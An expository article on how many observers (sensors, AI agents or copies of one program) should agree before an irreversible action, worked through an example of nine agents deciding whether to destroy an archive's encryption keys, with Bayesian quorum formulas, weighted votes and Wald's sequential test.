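# How many observers must agree before an irreversible action: thresholds for sensors, AI agents and copies

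## The decision and its two possible errors

A quorum rule sets how many members of a group must report in favour of an action before the group takes it. Sensor networks, social animals, and the panels of AI systems that now check facts and review code all use such rules. The number matters most when a mistaken action cannot be undone.

Suppose nine AI agents watch a company's archive for intruders. The response to a break-in is to destroy the archive's encryption keys, after which nobody, including the owner, can ever read it again. Seven agents report an intruder, and the other two report that all is well. Under a simple majority rule, the keys would be destroyed. Whether that is wise depends on how often such agents err and in which direction, how common break-ins are, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, none of which is included in the vote count.

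### Two errors, two rates

An observer is any sensor, person or AI agent that reports either "act" or "do not act". Action is either warranted or not, so there are four possible outcomes, which *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) calls correct detection, missed detection, false alarm and correct rejection. For the archive, a false alarm is a report of an intruder who is not there, and a missed detection is a report of no intruder when there is one. The group can make the same two errors, by acting when it should not or by failing to act when it should.

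The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that an observer reports "act" when action is wrong, and the hit rate, h, is the probability that it does so when action is right. Suppose the archive's agents have f = 0.1 and h = 0.9. Each agent then raises the alarm on one quiet night in ten and misses one break-in in ten.

Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known result on group decisions, combines both rates into a single figure for accuracy. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, object that one figure hides which mistake the voters make. Accuracy is an average of h, weighted by how often action is right, and 1 − f, weighted by how often it is wrong. If break-ins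 happen on one night in 1,000, an agent that never reported anything would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every break-in. The archive's agents would be far more useful, even though their accuracy is only 90%.

Marshall and colleagues also give a condition for large groups, that the quorum, as a share of the members, must lie between f and h. Majority rule is a special case that meets this condition only when f is below one half and h is above it. For the archive, the condition allows any share between 10% and 90%, so it does little to determine the quorum.

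Both rates depend on how much evidence the observer needs before reporting. Lynn and colleagues give the example of a scowl, which may signal threat or concentration. Someone who treats even a faint scowl as a threat will catch nearly every real threat but misjudge many people who are thinking hard. A lower cutoff therefore raises both h and f. Marshall and colleagues let each member choose the cutoff that suits the harm each error would do. When wrong action is very harmful or action is rarely right, they find that the group should typically use a quorum below one half, because its members become so cautious that most stay silent even when action is right. But Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that when the rates are fixed, making wrong action more harmful never lowers the best quorum. The archive example holds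 h and f fixed.

### How much evidence the action requires

Before any agent reports, the chance of a break-in on a given night is 1 in 1,000, so the prior odds against one are 999 to 1. A report shifts those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if action is right than if it is wrong. For a report of "act", the ratio is h/f = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a single alarm cuts the odds against a break-in to 111 to 1, and the chance of one is still under 1%. A report of "do not act" has a ratio of (1 − h)/(1 − f) = 1/9, so it multiplies the odds against a break-in by 9.

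The costs come in next. Acting has the lower expected cost when

P(action is right, given the reports) × harm from a missed action ≥ P(action is wrong, given the reports) × harm from a wrong action.

Dividing through turns the probabilities into odds. The odds after the reports are the prior odds times the combined likelihood ratio of all the reports, so the condition becomes

combined likelihood ratio ≥ prior odds against × (cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of a missed action) = R.

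If destroying the keys needlessly is 100 times as bad as leaving an intruder in place, the required evidence R is 999 × 100 = 99,900. The nine reports together must be at least 99,900 times as probable on the night of a break-in as on a quiet night.

| Quantity | Value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Observers, n | 9 |
| Hit rate, h | 0.9 |
| False alarm rate, f | 0.1 |
| Prior probability that action is right | 1 in 1,000 |
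| Cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of a missed one | 100 |
| Required evidence, R | 99,900 |

The formula is standard. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a thesis on detection, gives the same threshold in a slightly more general form that also allows for costs attached to correct decisions. Li and Hai call the threshold κ and explain that the odds should come from past cases whose truth is known, and the cost ratio from expressing both errors in a common unit.

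Both parts of R are hard to estimate for rare events. If the chance of a break-in lay anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, R would range from 9,900 to 999,900. Li and Hai work out the best quorum across the whole plausible range and check whether it changes. The thesis describes an alternative, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which caps the probability of a false alarm and then detects as many real events as that cap allows. This requires no prior odds or explicit values for how bad each error is, but somebody still has to choose the cap, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some view of how bad a wrong action would be.

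### Counting the reports

A k-of-n rule is the simplest way to turn reports into a decision: act if and only if at least k of the n observers report "act". The number k is the threshold, or quorum. Raising it makes a wrongful shutdown less likely but a missed break-in more likely. At k = 1, one false alarm is enough, so when there is no break-in the nine agents would destroy the keys with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. At k = 9, a wrongful shutdown would take nine false alarms at once, which has a probability of one in a billion, but the agents would respond to a real break-in only 39% of the time, because all nine would have to notice it.

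These figures come from multiplying the rates of separate observers, which is valid only if the observers are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated given the true state of the world. Independent observers can still agree most of the time. During a real break-in, most of nine good agents will raise the alarm because of the break-in itself. Independence means that one agent's false alarm doesn't make another's more likely. If all nine read the same corrupted log, or are copies of one program with the same input, the one-in-a-billion event can become a one-in-ten event, because the nine reports then carry only as much information as one.

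### Degrees of irreversibility

Every action is irreversible in the strict sense, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work, which can't be recovered. He suggests a continuum from reversible to irreversible, based on what it would cost to restore things. Recent work on AI agents takes much the same view. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a method for blocking agents' risky actions, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when nothing can compensate for it or when compensation would cost too much.

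The difficulty of restoration depends on arrangements made beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists what an exact restoration needs: a full record of the earlier state, the power to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A spare set of the archive's keys in a bank vault would supply the record, but the agents could not restore the keys on their own if a bank employee had to open the vault. Delay also makes undoing harder. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files from a saved snapshot, they recovered the original contents but erased legitimate later edits.

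People can also disagree about whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a register that sorts 536 software tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility, and one of the two then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 ratings he approved, 75 matched the register, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one. An AI system had proposed most of those ratings, so the mismatch doesn't measure anyone's accuracy. But it does suggest that calling a tool "reversible" takes judgement about the tool and its surroundings, and that careful readings can differ.

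Irreversibility affects R through the costs of the errors. If the agents could fetch the spare keys themselves, at the same cost as a missed break-in, the cost ratio would drop from 100 to 1, and R from 99,900 to 999. Permanence alone does not make R large. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but is no reason for special precautions.

Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting. If an intruder leaves at dawn with a copy of the archive, no later shutdown will undo the theft. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where both emissions and the money spent to cut them may be irrecoverable, and concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A deadline can also make a miss permanent. If the intruder will still be there tomorrow and nothing leaks in the meantime, a miss tonight only delays the shutdown by a day, so R is high. If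 tonight is the last chance, a miss means losing everything the intruder can take, so R is lower. The example's cost ratio of 100 compares two permanent losses and leaves out the option of waiting for another reading, which changes the problem enough to need separate treatment.

### Evidence, agreement and control

R determines whether the evidence is strong enough. Discussions of quorums often confuse this with whether all members will reach the same decision and who can trigger the action, but a system can get any one of the three right and fail on the others.

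Agents can follow the same quorum rule and still disagree about whether to act. If the quorum is six and the network drops some messages, one agent may receive all seven alarms and start to destroy the keys, while another receives only five and keeps writing new records into an archive that is about to become unreadable. Both have applied the rule correctly to the alarms they received. Sensor networks without a central collector deal with part of this problem through consensus algorithms. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes algorithms in which each sensor repeatedly combines its value with those of its neighbours until the whole network settles on one figure. The network can still settle on a wrong figure. For example, nine agents that all start from the same corrupted log will immediately agree that there was a break-in,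 even if there wasn't one.

The thesis multiplies likelihood ratios on the assumption that sensors form their reports without communicating. Agents that exchange views before they report may agree more easily, but one agent's mistake can then spread to the rest, so that the count of alarms overstates the evidence.

Credentials determine who can carry out or block the action. If every agent holds a password that deletes the keys, one faulty or hijacked agent can delete them alone, so the threshold in practice is one, even if the written rule requires seven reports. If nine agents each hold a fragment of the password and all nine fragments are needed, any one agent can block a shutdown that the evidence amply supports. Raising k, the number of reports the written rule requires, changes neither situation.

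### What each kind of evidence can supply

Theory lets us calculate the best rule exactly from assumed rates, odds and losses. It can also show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, especially independence. But it cannot establish that nine actual agents have a false alarm rate of 0.1, or that their errors are unrelated.

Experiments can measure such things because the experimenter knows the right answer. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of task, including checking claims against evidence and reviewing computer programs. In the mathematical task, half of the solutions contained a planted error. Break-ins at an archive are far rarer, but it takes many errors to measure h and f and to see how often different models fail on the same item. Li and Hai limit their findings to those benchmarks and that set of models, and none of the votes triggered an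 action with lasting consequences.

Operating records come from decisions with real stakes, but they contain very few break-ins. With one check a night and a break-in on one night in 1,000, the archive would have a break-in about every 2.7 years. Collecting ten cases, barely enough for a rough estimate of the hit rate, would take 27 years, and the owner would surely have replaced the agents several times by then. False alarms are much easier to count, since almost every night passes without a break-in. But a wrongful shutdown may destroy the evidence that it was wrongful, because once the keys are gone, nobody can open the archive to check whether there was an intruder.

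## Theory: how many independent reports justify the action

Seven of the archive's nine agents have reported an intruder, and the other two have reported that all is well. Together, their reports fall slightly short of the required evidence, R = 99,900. Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, is enough to show this.

### From Bayes' rule to a quorum

If the observers are independent, the likelihood ratio of all their reports together is the product of the separate ratios. Each report of "act" contributes a factor of h/f, and each report of "do not act" contributes a factor of (1 − h)/(1 − f). When k of n observers report "act" and the other n − k do not, the combined ratio is

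(h/f)^k × ((1 − h)/(1 − f))^(n − k).

It makes no difference which k observers raised the alarm, because for now they are all equally reliable. The group should act when this product is at least R. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

k ln(h/f) − (n − k) ln((1 − f)/(1 − h)) ≥ ln R.

The first term is the evidence for acting, and the second is the evidence against. Collecting everything that contains k on the left and dividing gives the threshold:

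k ≥ [ln R + n ln((1 − f)/(1 − h))] / ln[h(1 − f)/(f(1 − h))].

The quorum is the smallest whole number that satisfies this inequality. The division is valid only if h is greater than f, which means an alarm is evidence for acting. If the right-hand side is above n, even a unanimous group has too little evidence to act. If it is zero or below, the group should act whatever the observers report.

For the archive, ln R is 11.51. The ratios h/f and (1 − f)/(1 − h) both equal 9, and ln 9 is 2.197. The right-hand side is (11.51 + 9 × 2.197)/4.394 = 7.12, so the quorum is eight.

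Each alarm multiplies the odds of a break-in by 9 and each contrary report divides them by 9, so one of each cancels out and only the margin between them matters. A margin of five multiplies the odds by 9⁵ = 59,049, which is too little, while a margin of six multiplies them by 531,441, which is enough. An odd number of agents can't split by exactly six, so they need a margin of at least seven. Nine agents therefore need eight alarms, eleven need nine, and seven must be unanimous. Five agents can't justify the action even if all of them raise the alarm, because that multiplies the odds by only 59,049.

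A split of seven to two also has a margin of five, which puts the probability of a break-in at 98.3%. That is too low to justify a shutdown. A needless shutdown is 100 times as bad as a missed intruder, so the owner should want odds of at least 100 to 1, or a probability just above 99%.

The table shows what would happen under each quorum. The last column gives the total expected harm over 1,000 nights, treating each night as a separate decision and counting one missed break-in as one unit of harm.

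| Rule | Wrongful shutdown on a quiet night | Shutdown during a break-in | Expected harm per 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 1 in 1,100 | 99.9% | 89 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 16,000 | 99.2% | 6.4 |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 330,000 | 94.7% | 0.35 |
| 8 of 9 | 1 in 12 million | 77.5% | 0.23 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 38.7% | 0.61 |
| Never act | none | none | 1 |

Majority rule would do 89 times as much harm as having no agents at all. Raising the threshold from seven agents to eight means missing another 17 break-ins in every 100, but the change is still worthwhile because it makes wrongful shutdowns about 37 times rarer.

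### Why the margin counts and the percentage doesn't

When observers are equally good at recognising both states of the world (h = 1 − f), a threshold should be set by the margin, which is the number of votes for minus the number against. Many institutions instead use percentages, such as two thirds of a committee. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) traces the point to Condorcet and compares two juries. In one, all 12 jurors vote to convict. In the other, 507 of 1,000 do. If the jurors are equally competent and independent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 and the first jury's is only 12.

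Condorcet's formula assumes that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. List makes the prior probability a variable and tabulates the margin required for different combinations of competence, prior and certainty. One entry, which almost exactly matches the archive, gives a margin of six for voters who are right 90% of the time, a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a required certainty of 99%.

Requiring a fixed percentage of votes can even make a larger group perform worse. If jurors are right only 60% of the time, with the same prior and certainty, List finds that a conviction needs a margin of 29 votes. A jury of 29 must therefore be unanimous, while a jury of 600 needs only 315 votes, or 52.5%. If a two-thirds majority is required instead, the chance of convicting a guilty defendant shrinks towards zero as the jury grows, because only about 60% of a large jury will vote to convict.

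The count of 507 votes is somewhat suspicious, though. If jurors are right 60% of the time, 1,000 of them should split roughly 600 to 400 one way or the other, and 507 is at least six standard deviations from both. Anyone who saw such a count should doubt the assumed competence or independence before trusting the margin.

The margin rule also fails when h and 1 − f differ, because an alarm and a contrary report then no longer cancel. Suppose the archive's agents had f = 0.01 and still had h = 0.9. An alarm would multiply the odds by 90, but a contrary report would divide them by only 9.9, because these agents would miss a break-in far more often than they would falsely report one. Together, the two reports would multiply the odds by about 9. List proves more generally that, for a given margin, a larger group gives stronger evidence for acting if 1 − f exceeds h, and weaker evidence if h exceeds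 1 − f. In these cases no fixed margin or percentage works for every group size, so the decision requires the full formula.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input of the archive example at a time and keeps nine agents throughout.

| Change | An alarm multiplies the odds by | A contrary report divides them by | Quorum | Break-ins that trigger a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
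| None (h = 0.9, f = 0.1, cost ratio 100) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 77% |
| f = 0.01 | 90 | 9.9 | 5 | 99.9% |
| f = 0.2 | 4.5 | 8 | 9 | 39% |
| f = 0.3 | 3 | 7 | none suffices | 0% |
| h = 0.99 | 9.9 | 90 | 8 | 99.7% |
| h = 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 20% |
| h = 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 8 | 2% |
| Cost ratio 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 95% |
| Cost ratio 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 77% |
| Cost ratio 10,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 39% |

The false alarm rate has by far the largest effect on the quorum. Cutting f to a tenth of its value makes each alarm ten times as strong, whereas raising h from 0.9 to 1 strengthens it by only 11%. A higher hit rate also makes contrary reports stronger evidence, which roughly offsets the stronger alarms, so the quorum is seven or eight for any h from 0.5 to 0.99. The hit rate does affect how often the group reaches that quorum when there is an intruder.

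This helps the owner because f is much easier to measure than h. A rough estimate of the hit rate h is enough to set the quorum in this example to within one report. The owner needs a better estimate to judge whether the system is worth having, since with h = 0.5 it would fail to respond to 98 of every 100 intruders.

The cost ratio has little effect on the best quorum because it enters the formula through its logarithm. Eight of nine is best for any ratio from about 60 to about 4,800, so the rule is the same whether a needless shutdown is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed intruder. The prior odds enter in the same way, and the best quorum is seven or eight for any chance of a break-in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A mistake about f could matter much more. If the agents' false alarm rate is actually 0.2 but the owner believes it is 0.1, the eight-of-nine rule will produce wrongful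 shutdowns about 230 times as often as the owner expects.

This applies to actions that are rarely right or very harmful when wrong, so that R is far above 1. When R is far below 1, as with a nearly harmless precaution against a common danger, the roles reverse and the hit rate matters more.

### From Condorcet to the optimal quorum

The first and simplest result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* dates to 1785. O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, applies it to software agents and calculates how accurate a majority vote is. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority vote of nine 90.1%. With agents that are right only 30% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right less than 10% of the time.

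O'Leary then considers the case where one option is more probable beforehand, and advises against a consensus vote when an agent's accuracy and that option's prior probability add up to less than 1. For a break-in at the archive the sum is 0.901, so an owner who followed this advice would ignore all nine agents, even though eight alarms out of nine raise the probability of a break-in to 99.98%. The advice is mistaken because it folds the prior into each agent's accuracy before counting the votes, which in effect counts the rarity of break-ins nine times instead of once, as Bayes' rule does. A low prior is a reason to require a higher quorum, but only sometimes a reason to abandon voting.

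The economists Sah and Stiglitz compared requiring unanimous approval with requiring only one approval. According to Li and Hai's summary, unanimity rejects more bad proposals but also more good ones. With two of the archive's agents, requiring both alarms would lead to a wrongful shutdown on 1% of quiet nights and a response to 81% of break-ins. Accepting either alarm would raise these figures to 19% and 99%.

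In the formula, one alarm and one contrary report cancel, leaving a ratio of 1. Requiring both alarms is therefore better when R is above 1, and accepting either is better when R is below 1. Above R = 81, even two alarms are too weak and the pair should never act, so a unanimous group can be too small to justify action, although people often treat unanimity as the safest possible standard. In a group of nine such agents, unanimity is usually excessive, because it is the best rule only when R is between about 4.8 million and 387 million.

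Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan solved the general problem in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). As Marshall and colleagues describe it, their solution handles unequal error costs, unequal prior probabilities and members of different ability together. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (2007), Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich use Bayes' rule to prove a result that reduces to the formula above when members are equally able. They also prove that as the quorum rises, the expected benefit climbs to a single peak and then falls. Someone who checks quorums one at a time can therefore stop at one that is better than both its neighbours, as eight is better than seven and nine for the archive.

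Marshall and colleagues require the quorum, as a share of the group, to lie between f and h. This condition follows from the behavior of very large groups, where the share of members who report "act" settles close to h when action is right and close to f when it is wrong. A quorum between the two therefore separates the cases almost perfectly. The formula gives the same result, because as n grows, ln R becomes negligible beside the term that contains n, and k/n approaches a value between f and h that depends only on those two rates. In small groups R still matters, and the best quorum can fall outside the range. For example, the seven archive agents must be unanimous, a quorum of 100%, even though their hit rate is only 90%.

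Marshall and colleagues simulate a case in which majority rule fails badly. Animals listen for a predator that is present 70% of the time, and fleeing needlessly is as harmful as failing to flee. The loudness of the sound each animal hears follows a bell curve, whose average is one standard deviation higher when the predator is present. Because the predator is usually present, a single animal does best to flee unless the sound is rather quiet. This gives h of about 0.91 and f of about 0.64, and the animal is right about 75% of the time.

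A large herd that decides by majority always flees, because about 91% of the animals vote to flee when the predator is present and 64% still do when it is absent. The herd is therefore right only in the 70% of cases where the predator is present, which is worse than one animal deciding alone. Marshall and colleagues raise the quorum to 75%, between the two voting rates, and accuracy approaches 100% as the herd grows.

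When Marshall and colleagues weight false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, the animals become so cautious that h drops to about 0.17 and f to about 0.03. A herd that requires a majority then never flees, while one with a quorum of 3.5% succeeds. At these rates, the formula gives a quorum of about 8% for a very large herd. Marshall and colleagues chose 3.5% from within the permitted range and did not try to find the best value.

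For a group of AI agents, the quorum and the agents' instructions therefore have to be set together. If the owner of the archive tells every agent to report only when nearly certain but leaves the quorum at eight, the system may never respond.

### Observers of unequal quality

So far every observer has had the same h and f. If they differ, each report should contribute its own likelihood ratio. Write hᵢ and fᵢ for the rates of observer i. The logarithms again turn the product into a sum, and the group should act when

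sum of wᵢ over the observers who report "act" ≥ ln R + sum of ln((1 − fᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)) over all observers,

where wᵢ = ln[hᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/(fᵢ(1 − hᵢ))].

This is a weighted vote. The weight wᵢ measures how far observer i's report can move the odds, from their lowest value after "do not act" to their highest after "act". An observer whose reports are unrelated to the truth has h = f and a weight of zero.

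Researchers in several fields arrived at this rule. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies people who share a goal but differ in ability. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush then set out when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted majority, or deference to a single expert. For sensors, Chair and Varshney derived what engineers now call the Chair-Varshney rule in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986). *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* credits Chow with the same result for programs that recognise patterns, and notes that political economists had studied a simpler version.

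Suppose one good sensor has h = 0.99 and f = 0.01, two poor ones have h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, and the decision has a threshold of R = 10. The good sensor reports "act" and both poor ones disagree. The good sensor's report multiplies the odds by 99, and each poor sensor's report divides them by 7/3, which gives a combined ratio of 18.2. This exceeds R, so the group should act even though the vote is two to one against. If both poor sensors reported "act" and the good one disagreed, the ratio would be 0.055 and the group should do nothing.

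The good sensor has a weight of 9.19, each poor sensor has a weight of 1.69, and the threshold is 8.59. The good sensor can therefore reach the threshold alone, while the two poor ones together get less than halfway. A simple majority vote of the three would trigger the action in 9.4% of the cases where it is unwarranted, more than nine times the 1% rate for the good sensor alone.

Whether the poor sensors have any influence depends on R as well as on the weights. At R = 30 the threshold rises to 9.69, so the good sensor needs at least one poor one to agree. The two poor sensors can then jointly block the action, although they could never trigger it without the good one. A better sensor can also be outweighed by worse ones. At R = 1, a sensor that is right 80% of the time in both states should be overruled by two opposing sensors that are right 70% of the time, because its report shifts the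 odds by a factor of 4 and theirs together shift them by a factor of 5.4.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* gives a related test, under which adding two members improves a group if their combined weight exceeds that of each existing member. The two poor sensors fail this test because their combined weight is 3.39, while an existing sensor has a weight of 9.19. The test is unnecessary for a correctly weighted vote, which can ignore a weak report whenever it would not change the decision.

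Weighting gains little, though, when the observers are fairly similar in accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee in which two members are right 65% of the time and three are right 80% of the time. The best weighted rule gives the weaker members half a vote each and is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a simple majority. An owner who has only a few past cases for estimating five sets of weights could easily lose more than those 1.2 percentage points through bad estimates, and might do better with equal votes.

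Members who know that they are weak can also correct an unweighted vote themselves. In another of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, one member is always right and two are right two thirds of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right in eight cases out of nine. If one weak member always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out, the expert decides, and the group is always right. The best quorum is the same whether members vote honestly or strategically, as in this example, provided that they share a goal and each sees only a yes-or-no signal. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that the best quorum can differ between the two ways of voting if members have degrees of confidence.

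### What the derivation assumes

The formula takes h and f as known. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that they often aren't in practice and proposes estimating them by counting. Since the correct answers aren't available, the method compares each sensor with the combined decision of all the others. This is reasonable when the others are usually right. But if they share a mistake, the one sensor that was right is counted as wrong, and its weight falls.

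The second assumption is independence, without which the group cannot simply multiply the ratios. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated errors, but the extended rule needs correlation coefficients for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole group. For nine agents, that is 502 coefficients in each state of the world.

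The formula also uses only yes-or-no reports. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) stresses that Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only for the information that such reports retain. An agent that is almost sure of an intruder counts the same as one that is barely suspicious enough to report, so a group whose members share how confident they are could do better than any quorum.

Lastly, the group decides once, at a fixed time, after receiving all its reports. When votes arrive one after another, *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) shows that the required lead depends on how many votes are in and how much time has passed. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes the option of collecting more reports when those received so far are not enough. At the archive, seven alarms out of nine fall just short. If a tenth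 independent agent also raised the alarm, eight of ten would give a margin of six, and the owner would be justified in destroying the keys.

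## Theory: when to wait for another observation

The eight-of-nine rule collects nine reports every night before deciding. This is usually wasteful, because two reports that all is well make eight alarms impossible. Sometimes nine reports are too few, as when seven are alarms, one short of the threshold, and a tenth report could decide whether to act. A sequential rule avoids both problems by checking after each report whether to act, stop or ask for another.

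### Wald's test

The standard rule of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the test to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met as wartime analysts at Columbia University. According to *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022), the American authorities found the test so useful for developing military equipment that they classified it under the Espionage Act.

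The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by the ratio of each new report. If the total reaches an upper bound, the group acts. If it falls to a lower bound, the group decides not to act. Anywhere in between, it asks for another report. The bounds depend on two error rates that the owner is willing to accept, α for wrong action and β for missed action:

upper bound = (1 − β)/α, lower bound = β/(1 − α).

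The upper bound limits mistaken actions because any sequence of reports that reaches it is at least that many times as probable when action is right as when it is wrong. The same is then true of the combined probability of all such sequences. If the bound is 900 and the group acts in 90% of the cases where it should, it acts in at most 0.1% of the cases where it shouldn't.

Suppose the owner of the archive accepts α = 0.001 and β = 0.1. The upper bound is then 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the lower bound is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1001. Each alarm multiplies the ratio by 9, so a lead of three alarms gives only 729, and action requires a lead of four, which gives 6,561. A lead of one contrary report gives about 0.111, just above the lower bound, so stopping without action requires a lead of two.

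The error rates are much lower than the owner asked for, because each report changes the odds by a factor of 9, so the evidence overshoots both bounds. A wrongful shutdown happens on about one quiet night in 6,600, and the test misses 1.2% of break-ins. A fixed sample needs nine agents to match both rates, while the sequential test uses an average of 2.5 reports on a quiet night and 4.9 during a break-in.

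But an error rate of 0.001 is far too high for this archive. With a check every night, one wrongful shutdown in 6,600 nights is about one every 18 years, and each would do 100 times as much harm as a missed break-in. The upper bound should be the required evidence, R = 99,900, which takes a lead of six alarms to reach. The table compares the rules, measuring harm as before and leaving out the cost of collecting reports.

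| Rule | Wrongful shutdown on a quiet night | Shutdown during a break-in | Average reports, quiet night | Average reports, break-in | Expected harm per 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 6 of 9 | 1 in 16,000 | 99.2% | 9 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, 8 of 9 | 1 in 12 million | 77.5% | 9 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Sequential, act at a lead of 4 | 1 in 6,600 | 98.8% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 15 |
| Sequential, act at a lead of 6 | 1 in 540,000 | 98.8% | 2.5 | 7.4 | 0.20 |

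The last rule does slightly less harm than the best fixed quorum and needs fewer than a third as many reports on a quiet night. However, it has no limit on the number of reports, and in about one break-in out of six it needs ten or more agents. The additional agents must be independent, because asking the first nine again won't help if they would only repeat themselves.

Collecting reports until there are enough alarms is safe if the rule requires alarms to outnumber non-alarms by a set lead. On a quiet night, the chance that alarms ever lead by six is 1 in 531,441, however many agents report. But if the rule requires only a fixed number of alarms, such as eight, an owner who keeps asking more agents will eventually get eight false alarms, after 80 agents on average.

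Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) prove in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whether action is right or wrong. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate how much the test saves over a fixed sample when evidence arrives continuously. If both error rates are equal, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%. It is 46% for error rates of 0.1 and 64% for 0.001, but a 74% saving requires error rates of about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

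The 36% guarantee no longer holds when the error rates differ, as they should for an irreversible action. Doerks and colleagues show that the saving can then shrink almost to nothing in whichever case takes longer to decide. At the archive, that case is a break-in, which is rare. For error rates of 0.001 and 0.1, their formulas give a saving of 38% when action is right (a break-in) and 76% when it is wrong (a quiet night). Almost every night is quiet, so the owner would nearly always get the larger saving.

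### The value of keeping an option open

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given. The owner also has to quantify the loss from delay to judge whether another report is worth the wait.

Suppose an irreversible action gains 1 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, and the group is 95% sure that it is right. Acting now has an expected value of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

This is positive, so if the choice were now or never, the group should act. Now suppose that conclusive news will arrive tomorrow, and that a day's delay costs a tenth of the gain. The group can wait and act only if the news is favourable, which is worth

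0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

Waiting is worth almost twice as much as acting now, even though the group is 95% sure. It avoids an expected loss of 0.5, while the delay reduces the expected gain by 0.095. Acting now would be better only if the delay reduced the gain by more than 0.5/0.95, or about 53%.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974 about projects such as building on wild land. Because development can't be undone, comparing average costs and benefits undervalues leaving the land alone if people will learn more about what it is worth and can still develop it later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply the same reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm should start an irreversible project only if the project's value exceeds its cost by enough to make up for losing the option to wait.

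The example leads to a general rule. Let p be the probability that action is right, L the loss from a wrong action and d the cost of delay, both as multiples of the gain. When conclusive news is coming, acting now is better if p − (1 − p)L is greater than p(1 − d), which simplifies to

p/(1 − p) > L/d.

A group that cannot wait needs odds of only L to 1, which in the example is 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Being able to wait raises the requirement to 100 to 1, or 99%. A group that waits can still act later, so in the formula for R, the loss from delay in effect replaces the loss from a missed action.

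This means the archive's agents should sometimes wait even when they have a quorum. Eight alarms out of nine put the odds of a break-in at about 4,800 to 1, which is more than enough to justify a shutdown if the agents must decide at once. But if a guard could find out for certain within an hour, then at the archive's cost ratio of 100 the agents should wait, unless the delay would lose more than about 2% of what a shutdown would save.

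Waiting can be worthwhile even if the new evidence is inconclusive. In the two-period example, suppose the group will get only one more report tomorrow, from an independent agent with the archive's rates, h = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The group would act if that agent reported "act" and hold back otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.72, still well above the 0.45 from acting now. Acting now is better only if delay reduces the gain by more than about 42%.

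### When irreversibility does not raise the threshold

Waiting is pointless if no further information is coming, so the ordinary threshold R applies even if the action is permanent.

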